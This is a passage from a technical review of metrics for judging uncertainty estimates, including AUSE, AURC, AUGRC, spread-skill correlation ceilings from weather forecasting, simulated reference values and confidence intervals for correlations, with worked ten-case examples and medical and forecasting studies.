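Optical flow methods estimate how each pixel moves between two video frames. To test the uncertainty of these estimates, researchers remove the most uncertain pixels step by step and plot the mean error of the rest, which gives a sparsification curve. The same procedure works for whole cases. In the table, the mean error is 0.147 for all ten cases and falls to 0.100 once cases 8, 9 and 10 are removed. Under a perfect ranking the curve would never rise, but here it rises to 0.118 with four cases left, because case 4 makes up a growing share of what remains.

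*Uncertainty Estimates and Multi-Hypotheses Networks for Optical Flow* (2018) points out that each model has a different best possible curve, so the raw curves are not comparable. Its solution is to subtract the best curve and take the area under the difference, called the area under the sparsification error, or AUSE. For N cases, *Structured SIR* (2026) computes it as an average:

AUSE = (1/N) Σ (mean error of the k least uncertain cases − mean error of the k cases with the smallest errors), summed over k = 1 to N

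In the table, this is the average gap between the fifth and sixth columns, 0.022. It measures how much avoidable error remains because the ranking is imperfect. A perfect ranking gives 0. A random ranking would give 0.072 on average here, but that figure depends on the errors, and *Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression* (2024) notes that AUSE has no clear upper bound.

Unlike Spearman, AUSE depends on the size of the errors. Researchers in depth estimation, which predicts the distance to every pixel from a single photograph, object that this mixes up accuracy with the quality of the uncertainty. If every error in the table were halved, their order would not change and Spearman would stay at 0.65, but AUSE would drop to 0.011. A more accurate model can therefore have a better AUSE than another without having better uncertainty. *Measuring and Modeling Uncertainty Degree for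 Monocular Depth Estimation* (Xiang, Barnes and colleagues, 2023) recommends Spearman instead.

The evidence includes a comparison of the paper's method with an earlier one, LDU, using the same kind of backbone network. The datasets are NYU (indoor photographs) and KITTI (street scenes). The error is the root mean square error in depth, and the last column divides AUSE by this error.

| Dataset | Method | Error | AUSE | Spearman | AUSE divided by error |
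|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NYU | LDU | 0.402 | 0.126 | 0.312 | 0.31 |
| NYU | Xiang and colleagues | 0.481 | 0.153 | 0.310 | 0.32 |
| KITTI | LDU | 3.076 | 0.326 | 0.670 | 0.11 |
| KITTI | Xiang and colleagues | 2.550 | 0.235 | 0.678 | 0.09 |

On both datasets, the two methods have nearly the same Spearman correlation, but the more accurate one has a better AUSE. The conflict between the two metrics is sharper across datasets, as all eleven models in the study had a higher Spearman correlation but a worse AUSE on KITTI than on NYU.

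Dividing AUSE by the error removes most of the conflict. The two methods are then almost equal on NYU, and KITTI has better values than NYU, in agreement with Spearman. This suggests that the problem is AUSE's units and that sparsification itself is sound. *Image Fidelity is Not Field Fidelity* (2026) also uses a normalised AUSE to compare ranking across conditions, and reports the raw value for reference. In the ten-case table, dividing AUSE by its value for a random order gives 0.31, and halving all the errors does not change this result.

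Xiang and colleagues compute Spearman correlations across the pixels within each image and then average over images, so their results don't test whether uncertainty identifies the worst images. Researchers have not settled on one measure. The 2024 regression paper recommends AUSE over Spearman, *Probabilistic Pyramidal Optical Flow via Iterated Extended Kalman Filtering over Image Resolutions* (2026) still calls AUSE the canonical measure, and *U²Flow* (2026) reports both.

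### AURC and AUGRC

A risk-coverage curve describes the same process from the other end. Coverage is the share of cases accepted, and selective risk is the failure rate among them, or their mean error if the error is continuous. The area under this curve is AURC. With R_k for the selective risk when the k least uncertain cases are accepted,

AURC = (1/N) Σ R_k

The average of the seventh column, 0.14, is the AURC. It is the failure rate among accepted cases, averaged over every possible coverage. Unlike AUSE, AURC doesn't subtract the best curve, so it reflects both the model's accuracy and the ranking. Jaeger and colleagues recommended it in 2022 as the primary measure for failure detection for this reason. In the earlier example, where case 8 becomes a failure, AURC worsens from 0.14 to 0.17.

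Two years later several of the same researchers changed their minds. Traub, Bungert and colleagues (2024), in *Overcoming Common Flaws in the Evaluation of Selective Classification Systems*, argue that selective risk is useful at one threshold but misleading when averaged over all of them. They propose generalised risk, which divides the number of accepted failures by the number of all cases, including rejected ones. The area under that curve is AUGRC:

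AUGRC = (1/N) Σ (failures among the k least uncertain cases / N)

The last column averages 0.10, which means that, averaged over the ten acceptance levels, one case in ten is an undetected failure.

AURC penalises confident errors more heavily than AUGRC does. Suppose the failure at rank 4 moves to the most confident place, and the three successes above it each move down by one. AURC rises from 0.14 to 0.32, while AUGRC rises only from 0.10 to 0.13. When staff accept only the most confident case and it is a failure, the selective risk is 100% but the generalised risk is only 10%. AURC gives this level of acceptance the same weight as the level at which staff accept all ten cases.

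The same move changes all six measures. Here the Pearson correlation is calculated from the evenly spaced uncertainties, and the last column gives the average over all random orders.

| Measure | Ten-case table | After the move | Perfect ranking | Random order |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pearson | 0.60 | 0.38 | 0.90 | 0 |
| Spearman | 0.65 | 0.42 | 1 | 0 |
| Failure AUROC | 0.81 | 0.67 | 1 | 0.5 |
| AUSE | 0.022 | 0.067 | 0 | 0.072 |
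| AURC | 0.141 | 0.324 | 0.065 | 0.300 |
| AUGRC | 0.100 | 0.130 | 0.060 | 0.165 |

After the move, AURC is worse than it would be for a random order, even though two of the three failures still have the highest uncertainty and failure AUROC is well above chance. AUSE also averages over accepted cases only, so it has the same weakness and is close to its random value.

The four cases of Zenk and colleagues show the same contrast with continuous errors. The harmful swap exchanges errors that differ by 0.4, which is 20 times the difference of 0.02 in the harmless swap. It raises AUGRC by exactly 20 times as much, but it raises AURC by 60 times as much because it also happens at the most confident end of the ranking.

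#### The case for AUGRC

Traub and colleagues require that a measure improve when either accuracy or ranking improves and the other stays the same. AURC breaks this rule. If the three failures in the table moved from ranks 4, 9 and 10 to ranks 6, 7 and 9, failure AUROC would fall from 0.81 to 0.76, but AURC would improve from 0.141 to 0.134. AUGRC would get worse, from 0.10 to 0.11.

AUGRC obeys the rule because it depends only on accuracy a and failure AUROC:

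AUGRC = (1 − AUROC) × a(1 − a) + ½(1 − a)²

The first term is the penalty for ranking mistakes, and the second is the value for a perfect ranking. For the table, the sum is 0.04 + 0.045 = 0.085. This is lower than the ten-level average of 0.10 because the formula treats coverage as continuous, and the gap shrinks as the number of cases grows.

To see whether this matters in practice, Traub and colleagues ranked 13 confidence scores on six image datasets, using 500 resamples of each test set. Switching from AURC to AUGRC changed the top three on five of the six. On CIFAR-10, a standard set of small photographs, one score rose from eighth to third when ranked on the original test set of familiar images. The score in first place, or the group tied for it, stayed the same on all six datasets, so using AURC could have misled only someone choosing among the runners-up.

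They also traced one reversal on CIFAR-10 to individual images. One method had better accuracy and ranking than another but a worse AURC. Of its 446 errors, the four most confident caused the first four peaks in its selective risk. The images behind the most confident errors were highly ambiguous or had wrong labels. AURC can therefore penalise a model heavily for disagreeing with a mistaken label.

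#### Replies and alternatives

Later work that keeps AURC mostly does so without defending its weighting. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, describe the objection and go on to give AURC a firmer statistical basis. They show that it equals the average loss after each case receives a weight of

−ln(1 − G)

where G is the share of cases with equal or lower confidence. The weights average 1. A failure at median confidence has a weight of 0.69, and one at the 99th percentile has a weight of 4.6, almost seven times as much. In AUGRC the ratio is two. Zhou and colleagues also show that AURC computed from a sample is generally biased but approaches the true value as the sample grows. Their aim is partly to train models directly on AURC, for which a known formula is more useful than an intuitive one.

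*Revisiting Reweighted Risk for Calibration* (Zhou, Gruber and colleagues, 2025), a follow-up with the same first author, concedes that AURC puts extremely large weights on high-confidence cases, whose relative order usually means little. It proposes a training objective that ignores the order among those cases.

Weighting confident errors heavily suits malware detection, because analysts can review only a small fraction of new apps and confident errors are accepted without review. *On the Reliability and Stability of Selective Methods in Malware Classification Tasks* (Herzog, Eusebi and Cavallaro, 2025) evaluates Android malware detectors by excess AURC, which is AURC minus the value for a perfect ranking. One detector's errors were concentrated at the scores that should indicate familiar, safe inputs. But Traub and colleagues note that subtracting the value for a perfect ranking doesn't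 remove the influence of accuracy. It also leaves the weights unchanged.

Whether AURC's preference is a flaw depends on coverage. In the example with failures at ranks 6, 7 and 9, a user who accepts half the cases meets no failures, rather than the one in the original table. But an alarm on the three most uncertain cases catches one failure rather than two. AURC favours users who accept few cases, while AUGRC gives more weight to those who accept most. AUGRC is the better default for a general comparison because a handful of cases cannot dominate it. If the user's coverage is known, both areas include many thresholds nobody would use, and Traub and colleagues suggest a partial AUGRC limited to the relevant range.

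Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026), in *ECUAS_n*, object that AURC and its variants depend only on the order of the uncertainties, so a system can state badly wrong probabilities without penalty. Their measure starts from the penalties for accepting a wrong answer and for rejecting an answer, then averages over possible values of the rejection penalty. A parameter n controls how severely it penalises confident errors. With n = 0 and an unlimited number of possible answers, a correct answer with stated uncertainty u receives a penalty of u, and a wrong one receives u − ln u. The penalty for a wrong answer is therefore 4.6 at 99% confidence and 1.2 at 50%. With n = 1, the penalties are 2.0 and 1.25. Estienne and colleagues recommend n = 0 where accepting a wrong answer would have severe consequences. That setting penalises confident errors with the same logarithm as AURC, but applies it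 to the stated probability instead of the position in the ranking.

This measure suits someone who will act on the stated probability. It is less suitable for an alarm based on ensemble disagreement, because disagreement is not necessarily a probability.

Two systems can make errors at the same positions in the uncertainty ranking, even if one system's confident errors are harmless and the other's are dangerous. *UtilityBench* (2026) proves that AURC, excess AURC and any other measure computed only from the sequence of right and wrong answers must score these systems equally. AUGRC does not solve this problem. Using a continuous error helps only if the size of the error reflects the harm.

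#### Differences in computation

Two published AURC values may not be comparable, even for the same kind of model, because they may be averaged over different ranges of coverage. *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal* (2026), a replication study of language models solving problems, could not determine which range the original study had used. For 300 problems at 63% accuracy, a perfect ranking has an AURC of about 0.01 if the average stops at 73.7% coverage and about 0.08 over the full curve.

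Pooling predictions from models with different confidence scales can also distort the AURC, because the same confidence value can mean different things for different models. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) uses five such models, each tested on a different fifth of the data. Merging their predictions into one list can give an AURC far from the average of the five models' AURCs.

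Tied scores also need a rule, because otherwise their order in the file would affect the result. *ShiftGuard* (2026) uses the expected risk under a random order within each tied group. AURC places the most weight on very low coverage, where there may be too little data to estimate the curve, as *Conservative Decisions with Risk Scores* (2025) found in simulations.

### Choosing a measure for the purpose

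Failure AUROC is enough to compare uncertainty estimates for one fixed model if the failure limit is meaningful. AUGRC adds nothing there, because both metrics rank methods identically at equal accuracy, which *One Score, Two Decisions* (2026) confirms on its own data. If the methods also change the model, AUGRC reported alongside accuracy is the better choice. AUGRC is also better for continuous errors without a natural limit, with the mean error replacing the failure rate. Comparisons between datasets need a normalised value. *When should we trust the annotation?* (2026) places AURC on a scale from 0 for a perfect ranking to 1 for a random one, which gives 0.32 for the ten-case table. Spearman is still useful as a quick description of continuous errors, but even an ideal uncertainty estimate may score well below 1.

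Deciding whether to accept a system requires setting a risk limit before the test. The natural measure is then the largest coverage that stays within that limit. If at most 15% of accepted cases may fail, the ten-case table allows eight acceptances. A 10% limit allows only three, because case 4 is a failure and accepting it pushes the risk above 10%. *SpanUQ* (2026) applies this measure to passages written by language models and finds that a 10% error limit allows about 80% coverage, judged against human annotations. Since a threshold may miss its target on new cases, *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) also measures the average gap between the intended risk and the risk on a separate test set, which an area under a curve does not show.

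Results at an operating point should be reported as plain counts. If the three most uncertain of the ten cases go to review, the system accepts seven (70% coverage), one of which is a failure, and the alarm catches two of the three failures with one false alarm. *ShiftGuard* reports the risk at 50%, 70%, 80% and 90% coverage alongside failure AUROC and AURC. Listing the risk at several coverage levels can show variation that an average hides. For the ten cases, those risks are 20%, 14%, 13% and 22%, so accepting fewer cases would not always make the accepted ones safer. A score that is better overall can also be worse at the chosen operating point. *One Score, Two Decisions* compared two confidence scores for matching medical terms to database entries. One had the better AUGRC (0.102 against 0.113) and the other was ahead by 8.2 percentage points at the operating point, but neither difference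 was statistically clear.

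## How high the correlation can be when the uncertainty is perfect

Even an uncertainty estimate that is exactly right about the likely size of every error often has a correlation with error of no more than 0.5. To reach 1, it would have to predict the actual size of each error. A measured correlation therefore means little unless we know what a perfect estimate would score on the same cases.

### One draw per case

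Suppose a model measures the width of two tumours. Its errors follow a Gaussian distribution (a bell curve), with a standard deviation of 2 mm for the first tumour and 4 mm for the second, and the model reports both standard deviations correctly. The second measurement will still be more accurate about 30% of the time, because small errors are the most common under both curves. Even if the second standard deviation were ten times the first, the second measurement would be more accurate 6% of the time.

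According to the Glossary of Meteorology's entry *Spread skill correlation*, the correlation may be low even in a perfect model because an uncertainty estimate gives the spread of the distribution an error comes from, and each case supplies only one error. Cases with low uncertainty nearly all have small errors, but cases with high uncertainty have both small and large ones, so a plot of error against uncertainty shows a wedge rather than a line.

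### Deriving the ceiling

Let s be the true spread for a case, and write its error as

e = s × w

where w is random noise that is independent of s and has the same distribution for every case. If the errors are Gaussian and e is their absolute size, w is the absolute value of a draw from a bell curve with standard deviation 1. A perfect estimate would state s itself, so the ceiling is the Pearson correlation between s and e.

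Let V be the variance of s divided by the square of its mean, and let c² be the same ratio for w. Because w is independent of s, the covariance of s and e is the mean of w times the variance of s. The variance of e is

Var(e) = mean(s)² × mean(w)² × [(1 + V)(1 + c²) − 1]

and the expression in square brackets equals V + c²(1 + V). Dividing the squared covariance by the product of the two variances cancels the means and leaves

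r² = V / [V + c²(1 + V)]

V measures how much the spread differs between cases. If every case has the same spread, V is 0 and so is the correlation, even though the stated uncertainty is correct every time. As V grows, r² approaches 1/(1 + c²). For a Gaussian error, the mean of w is √(2/π) and the mean of w² is 1, so c² is π/2 − 1, or about 0.57. The correlation then cannot exceed √(2/π), or about 0.80.

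Few sets of cases vary enough to come near that limit. The spread is often assumed to be log-normal, meaning that its logarithm follows a bell curve. If β is the standard deviation of the logarithm, V = exp(β²) − 1. With a β of 0.5, about two thirds of the cases have a spread between 0.6 and 1.65 times the median. The table gives the ceiling for three values of β, first for a single error per case and then for a case error that averages several independent errors. Averaging divides c² by the number of errors.

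| β | One error per case | Average of 5 errors | Average of 25 errors |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.36 | 0.66 | 0.89 |
| 0.5 | 0.53 | 0.81 | 0.95 |
| 1.0 | 0.72 | 0.92 | 0.98 |

The error of an organ outline combines errors at thousands of edge voxels. This helps explain how Zenk and colleagues could measure rank correlations of 0.69 to 0.88 with pairwise Dice, when a perfect uncertainty estimate for a single number might reach only 0.5. But the voxel errors are far from independent. If a network mistakes a neighbouring organ for part of the target, thousands of voxels are wrong for the same reason and count as roughly one independent error. Nobody knows the effective number of independent errors in a given outline, so we can't use the table to find the highest correlation possible for it. The table does show that correlations for whole images can't be compared with correlations for single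 numbers.

### What weather forecasters learned

Houtekamer derived the maximum correlation for log-normal spread in 1993, as Grimit and Mass recount in *Forecasting Mesoscale Uncertainty*. In 1998 Whitaker and Loughe warned that even a perfect ensemble need not show a high correlation. They added that the correlation should be higher where the spread varies more from day to day, which follows from V in the formula. In operational US forecasts, they found that the strength of the relationship varied from place to place with the variability of the spread. They also said that the spread should be most useful when it is unusually large or small. A case with average spread has much the same range of errors as all the cases together, so knowing its spread adds little.

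Grimit and Mass turned the argument into a simulation with these steps:

1. Draw a true spread from a log-normal distribution.
2. Draw between 2 and 50 ensemble members from a bell curve with that spread.
3. Draw the actual weather from the same curve.
4. Compute the ensemble's spread and the error of its mean.
5. Repeat for 10,000 fictional forecasts.

The ensemble is perfect by construction, so only chance can weaken the correlation. Grimit and Mass put β for real forecast ensembles at 0.3 to 0.5, which implies a maximum correlation of 0.36 to 0.53. In the studies they reviewed, correlations generally did not exceed 0.6 to 0.7. Correlations above 0.53 are possible if a study averages errors over a region or covers unusually variable conditions.

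The maximum correlation also depends on how forecasters measure spread and error. *Verifying the Relationship between Ensemble Forecast Spread and Skill* (Hopson, Weiss and Webster) gives a limit of √(2/π), or 0.80, for standard deviation against absolute error, and √(1/3), or 0.58, for variance against squared error. The second limit is lower because squaring makes the random part of the error more variable, raising c² from 0.57 to 2.

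They then examined European rainfall forecasts for the Brahmaputra basin, one to ten days ahead. To find the ceiling, they let a randomly chosen ensemble member stand in for the actual rainfall. This "perfect model" had correlations of 0.49 to 0.68, depending on the lead time, and the real forecasts had 0.33 to 0.41. At one lead time the real correlation was 0.33 and the ceiling 0.68, while at another they were 0.36 and 0.49. The two real correlations look alike, but the first is about half of what was possible and the second nearly three quarters. Hopson and colleagues therefore propose a relative score:

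(measured correlation − reference correlation) / (perfect-model correlation − reference correlation)

The reference can be 0 or the correlation of a simple statistical model, for example one in which the error depends only on the amount of rain forecast.

They also propose grouping cases with similar spread and correlating each group's average error with its average spread. Averaging removes most of the chance variation, so the perfect model scores close to 1. But forecasts with no skill produced a wide range of values on this test, and the range for the real forecasts overlapped with those of both the no-skill forecasts and the perfect model. So a correlation near 1 between group averages is much weaker evidence of good uncertainty estimates than it looks.

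*Assessing the ensemble spread-error relationship* (2014) raises the more basic objection that the correlation mixes the reliability of the ensemble with the stability of the physical system. The paper recommends reporting both the ceiling and how close the ensemble comes to it. In its tests on temperature and river flow, statistical correction made the link between spread and error as reliable as in a perfect ensemble. But the correction also removed some of the potential information in the varying spread, so an estimate can reach its ceiling partly because the ceiling is lower.

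#### Small ensembles

These ceilings assume that the true spread is known, but an ensemble only estimates it. With Gaussian members and a β of 0.5, sampling noise lowers the ceiling from 0.53 to about 0.42 for five members and 0.50 for twenty. With a β of 0.3, it lowers the ceiling from 0.36 to 0.23 for five members.

Spaeth and Roberts (2026), in *Ensemble size effects on conditional reliability estimates*, studied the same noise in plots of squared error against ensemble variance. For a perfect ensemble of unlimited size, the best-fitting line has a slope of 1 (after a small correction for the error in the ensemble mean). For a finite one the expected slope is

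variance of the true spread / (variance of the true spread + variance of the sampling noise)

where "spread" means the ensemble variance. The line flattens because the cases with the highest measured spread include some whose members landed far apart by chance. Their errors are smaller than the measured spread implies. Spaeth and Roberts also show how to estimate the sampling noise from the ensemble members alone, so computing the expected slope requires no labels.

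They applied this to European temperature forecasts for the fourth week ahead, using ensembles of ten or fewer members. The slopes were well below 1, but over about 85% of the map they did not differ significantly from those expected of a perfect ensemble of the same size. Even so, anyone using the forecasts loses information. When ten members estimated the chance of a near-normal temperature, 90% of the stated probabilities lay between 10% and 60%, but near-normal temperatures occurred between 27% and 34% of the time across that range. With 100 members, the stated probabilities narrowed to between 19% and 41%, and the actual frequencies widened to between 23% and 36%.

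An ensemble of five neural networks has the same sampling noise. The theory also assumes that the truth is one more draw from the distribution that produced the members. This assumption fails when the networks share an error, and adding more members does not fix that.

Rupp, Spaeth and Birner (2026), in *A spread-versus-error framework to reliably quantify the potential for subseasonal windows*, list three causes of a flat spread-error slope: sampling noise, too little real variation in the spread, and a model that misrepresents that variation. Adding ensemble members helps only with sampling noise. Over eastern Canada, the slope stayed very low even with 100 members, which they attribute to a lack of real variation. Elsewhere, averaging over time made ten-member ensembles about as reliable as larger ones.

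#### When spread and error match on average

Forecasting centres often check an ensemble by comparing its average variance with its average squared error. Dirkson and Buehner (2025), in *Are We Misdiagnosing Ensemble Forecast Reliability?*, prove that a reliable ensemble must pass this test but that an unreliable one can pass it too. After a correction for ensemble size, the expected difference between the two averages is

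variance bias − 2 × covariance bias − (mean bias)²

The variance bias is a single member's variance over time minus that of the true weather. The covariance bias is the covariance between two members minus the covariance between a member and the truth. In one simulation, the members had a variance of 4 and the truth had a variance of 1, so the variance bias was 3. The two covariances were 3.3 and 1.8, so the covariance bias was 1.5. The variance bias minus twice the covariance bias was 3 − 2 × 1.5 = 0, and the ensemble passed.

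It was still systematically wrong. When the forecast was far from normal, the truth tended to lie among the least extreme members. The averages matched anyway because errors in different situations cancelled out. Calculating a ceiling from stated uncertainties assumes that they are right case by case, and comparing averages does not test that assumption.

### Right-or-wrong outcomes

When a prediction is either right or wrong, the perfect uncertainty estimate is the true probability of failure. Suppose half the cases fail 5% of the time and the other half 25% of the time, and the estimate gives exactly these probabilities. Five sixths of the failures are in the high-risk half, but so are 44% of the successes. The failure AUROC is therefore only 0.70, and the correlation between the estimated risk and the outcome is 0.28.

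Both ceilings have simple formulas. If m is the overall failure rate, the correlation is the standard deviation of the true risks divided by √[m(1 − m)]. Here that is 0.10/0.357. The failure AUROC is

½ + D / [4m(1 − m)]

where D is the average absolute difference in risk between two randomly chosen cases. In the example D is 0.10 and m is 0.15, which gives 0.5 + 0.10/0.51 = 0.70.

These ceilings depend on the available information. Suppose an additional scan shows that the high-risk half consists of two equal groups, one with a risk of 5% and the other with a risk of 45%. The overall failure rate is still 15%, but the ceiling for failure AUROC rises from 0.70 to 0.79, and the ceiling for the correlation rises to 0.49. An AUROC of 0.92 to 0.94, which Hémon and colleagues measured for organ outlines, is possible only if most failures come from cases whose risk is far above average.

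Grimit and Mass simulated a right-or-wrong version of the weather problem. They divided the possible temperatures into ten equally likely ranges and counted a forecast as a success if the temperature fell in the predicted range. They scored the stated chance of success with the Brier score, the average squared difference between a probability and an outcome coded as 0 or 1. With a β of 0.5, probabilities taken directly from a perfect 50-member ensemble scored only 16.4% better than always stating the average success rate. For calibrated probabilities, this improvement equals the squared correlation between probability and outcome, so the correlation was about 0.40.

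In the same simulation, predictions based only on the ensemble's variance gave an improvement of 2.5%, compared with 9.5% for entropy across the ten ranges and 10.3% for the share of members in the most popular range. The variance doesn't depend on how close the forecast is to a boundary between ranges, where a tiny error can make it fail. When the size of the error mattered instead, the variance did better than the other two. An uncertainty estimate can therefore be good for one definition of failure and poor for another.

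### A simulated reference instead of an oracle

The formulas require assumptions about how the spread varies across cases. *Confidence curves for UQ validation* (Pernot, 2022) avoids these assumptions by starting from the stated uncertainties. In Pernot's field, the prediction of chemical properties, researchers usually compare a sparsification curve with the best possible one, known as the oracle. Pernot objects that the oracle represents a case in which every error is exactly as large as its stated uncertainty. Valid uncertainties typically reach a correlation of only about 0.5, so they can be far from the oracle without being faulty.

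His alternative is to simulate errors as they would be if the stated uncertainties were correct. Pernot (2024), in *Validation of ML-UQ calibration statistics using simulated reference values*, sets out the procedure:

1. Choose a shape for the error distribution, such as a bell curve, with mean 0 and standard deviation 1.
2. For each case, draw a number from that distribution and multiply it by the stated uncertainty. This is the simulated error.
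3. Compute the statistic of interest, such as the Spearman correlation, between the stated uncertainties and the simulated errors.
4. Repeat the draws about 10,000 times and average the results to get the reference value.
5. Compute the same statistic with the real errors, and check whether its confidence interval includes the reference value.

For a sparsification curve, the procedure gives a reference curve with a band around it. Pernot (2022) tested this on two artificial datasets with the same set of uncertainties. In the first, the errors were drawn from distributions with the stated spreads, and the curve followed the reference. In the second, all errors came from a single distribution, and removing the most uncertain cases did not lower the error. The oracle could not have confirmed that the uncertainties were valid for the first dataset, because it is computed from the errors alone.

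Comparison with the reference can also show whether uncertainties are too large or too small overall, provided the curve shows the actual size of the error. For 2,040 predictions by a random forest, a standard machine-learning method, the stated uncertainties were too large by a factor of about √2. The distance from the reference was 9.5, far above the limit of 1.1 expected from chance. After Pernot divided every uncertainty by √2, the distance fell to 0.77, below the new limit of 0.83. The division didn't change the ranking of the uncertainties, so their correlation with error could not have shown that they were too large or that they had been corrected.

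The first step is the weak point because the shape of the error distribution is usually unknown. In the 2024 paper, the scaled errors in at least seven of nine chemistry datasets had more extreme values than a bell curve would produce. Extreme values make w more variable, which lowers the ceiling. With a β of 0.5, replacing the bell curve with a heavier-tailed Student's t distribution (six degrees of freedom) reduces the Pearson ceiling from 0.53 to 0.47. Pernot recommends trying both shapes. If the reference value changes by more than its statistical uncertainty, he advises against using the correlation for validation, except to check that it is positive.

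He prefers a sparsification curve based on the root mean square error. The expected squared error equals the squared uncertainty whatever the shape of the distribution, so the distribution chosen in the first step hardly affects the reference curve, though it still affects the width of the band. The 2024 paper also found that the reference correlation differs strongly between datasets, so a correlation of 0.4 on one dataset may be closer to perfect than 0.5 on another.

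The same idea works for failure AUROC if the model outputs a probability of failure. Each simulated case fails with its predicted probability, and the average AUROC over many simulations is the reference. Ensemble disagreement is not in units of error or probability, so each level of disagreement must first be converted into a typical error or failure rate using labelled cases.

Grimit (2004), in *Probabilistic mesoscale forecast error prediction using short-range ensembles*, made such a conversion by collecting the past errors of forecasts with similar spread. In an archive of 361 wind and temperature forecasts, these past errors predicted the range of forecast errors better than the ensemble's own distribution did, because the ensemble was biased and badly calibrated.

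### The advice to drop Spearman correlation

*Uncertainty Quantification Metrics for Deep Regression*, by Lind, Xiong and colleagues, advises against using Spearman correlation to evaluate uncertainty. Much of the evidence comes from artificial data. In one dataset, the input x lies between −1 and 1, and the outcome includes Gaussian noise with a standard deviation of 0.4|cos(1.5πx)|. Lind and colleagues used the true noise distribution as the uncertainty estimate on 1,000 test cases and obtained a Spearman correlation with error of 0.028. If a perfect estimate really had almost no rank correlation with error, Spearman correlation would be useless for evaluating uncertainty.

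They explain the result by pointing to inputs near x = 0, where the uncertainties are nearly equal but the errors differ greatly. They add that this effect is weaker in small test sets, because fewer cases lie close together, and that the correlation therefore converges to zero as the test set grows. The errors near x = 0 do differ in this way, but this is the one-draw effect, which lowers the correlation only as far as its ceiling. The claims about test set size are wrong, because adding test cases makes the measured correlation more stable without moving it towards zero.

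These calculations are not from the paper and use only its published settings and results. For this noise, V is π²/8 − 1, or 0.23, and the Pearson ceiling is 0.50. The ceiling would be 0.36 if 0.4|cos(1.5πx)| were a variance, but the paper defines it as a standard deviation. Numerical integration gives a Spearman correlation of 0.54. With 1,000 cases, chance would move the correlation by only about 0.03, so 0.028 is far below the range plausible under perfect uncertainty.

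The paper's sparsification results also contradict the near-zero correlation. The AUSE for the true distribution was 0.23, while a random order would give about 0.66. In another dataset, the outcomes lie on two mirrored curves, and an ensemble predicts the midpoint between them. Its AUSE was 0.007, against about 0.44 for a random order, so the ensemble's uncertainty ranked the errors almost perfectly. The Spearman correlation should therefore be close to 1, but the paper reports −0.04.

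All the Spearman values for the artificial datasets lie between −0.04 and 0.04, as they would if the two lists being compared were unrelated. This looks like a computing error. A common mistake may explain it, though this is a guess. Sorting functions in many programming languages return the case numbers in sorted order, which are easily mistaken for the rank of each case. Correlating two such lists gives a value near zero unless the orders agree almost exactly, and the value shrinks as the number of cases grows.

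The near-zero correlations are not a reason to choose AUSE, though there are still others, such as the weight it gives to large errors. As Lind and colleagues point out, AUSE also fails to reach its ideal value of 0 when the uncertainty is perfect. In their dataset with constant noise, the true distribution had an AUSE of 0.59 and a Spearman correlation of 0.008. The near-zero correlation is correct there because every case has the same uncertainty, so the cases can't be ranked by it.

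## Checking that the correlation is not an artefact

A correctly computed correlation between uncertainty and error can still be misleading. It can arise by chance in a small test set. It can also arise from pooling cases from several hospitals, even if uncertainty doesn't rank the cases correctly within any one of them. Anything that raises both error and uncertainty, such as a small organ or a long answer, can also produce a correlation.

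### Sampling error

A Spearman correlation of 0.5 on 40 cases has a 95% interval of roughly 0.21 to 0.71. The usual calculation first moves the correlation to a scale on which chance variation is about the same size everywhere:

z = ½ ln[(1 + ρ)/(1 − ρ)]

The standard error of z is about √[1.06/(n − 3)]. For ρ = 0.5 and n = 40, z is 0.55 and its standard error is 0.17. The interval for z runs from 0.22 to 0.88, which converts back to a ρ between 0.21 and 0.71. A correlation of 0.21 would make a weak alarm, while 0.71 matches the best result Zenk and colleagues obtained on Covid scans. With 400 cases, the interval for ρ narrows to between 0.42 and 0.57.

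For failure AUROC, the number of failures can matter more than the number of cases. By a standard approximation, an AUROC of 0.80 on 200 cases has a confidence interval of 0.63 to 0.97 if 10 of the cases are failures, and 0.74 to 0.86 if 100 are. *Performance uncertainty in medical image analysis* (2026) similarly reports that classification needs much larger test sets than segmentation for equally good intervals, probably because a right-or-wrong outcome carries only one bit of information per case.

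#### Many segments from few patients

These formulas assume independent cases. In *Uncertainty estimation for reliable neural network-based radiotherapy dose modelling*, Schneider, Eberhardt and colleagues (2026) trained networks to predict the radiation dose from each segment, one of the many beam shapes that make up a treatment plan. Their 6,713 segments came from 130 patients, and the test set had 2,374 segments from 45 patients. Across those segments, an ensemble's uncertainty had a Spearman correlation of 0.67 with the mean absolute error.

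If the 2,374 segments were independent, the interval would be 0.65 to 0.69. But all of a patient's segments pass through the same body, so their errors and uncertainties tend to be alike. The intraclass correlation (ICC) measures this likeness. It is 0 if two segments from one patient are no more alike than segments from different patients, and 1 if they are identical. With m segments per patient, n segments carry about as much information on a correlation as

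n / [1 + (m − 1) × ICC of uncertainty × ICC of error]

independent cases. If both ICCs were 0.5, which is an assumption for illustration, the 2,374 segments would be worth about 170 cases and the interval would be 0.57 to 0.75. If each patient's segments were identical, they would be worth 45 cases and the interval would be 0.46 to 0.81.

Resampling by patient avoids having to guess the ICCs:

1. Draw 45 patients at random from the 45, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
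2. Take every segment of each drawn patient, and take them twice if the patient appears twice.
3. Compute the correlation.
4. Repeat this several thousand times. The middle 95% of the results is the interval.

Hémon and colleagues used 10,000 such resamples for their failure-detection results, since one patient's scan contains many organs. Schneider and colleagues resampled by patient for their calibration error but gave no intervals for their correlations. To compare two uncertainty estimates, a researcher should compute both on every resample and take the interval of the difference, because the same hard patients affect both.

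The independent unit isn't always a patient. *Counterfactual Analysis of Extent Leakage from Annotation-Derived Prompts* (2026) groups 681 colonoscopy images into 273 video sequences because neighbouring frames are nearly identical. It also resamples the three training runs of each model, since an interval based on patients alone applies only to the particular networks that were trained.

Resampling can't make up for having too few patients. One test set in *Component-Adaptive and Lesion-Level Supervision for Improved Small Structure Segmentation in Brain MRI* (2026) has 12 scans of six patients. Even if one method beats another in all six patients, the p-value of the exact test cannot fall below 0.031, or 0.125 after correction for four comparisons.

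#### Small p-values and the best of many

A correlation of 0.5 on 40 cases has a p-value of about 0.001. A correlation this strong would be rare if uncertainty and error were unrelated, but the p-value doesn't measure how useful the uncertainty is. With 2,374 independent cases, even a correlation of 0.05 has a p-value of about 0.015. Suppose the worst 10% of those cases are failures, and error and uncertainty both follow bell curves. Reviewing the most uncertain fifth would then catch about 23% of the failures, compared with 20% for a random fifth.

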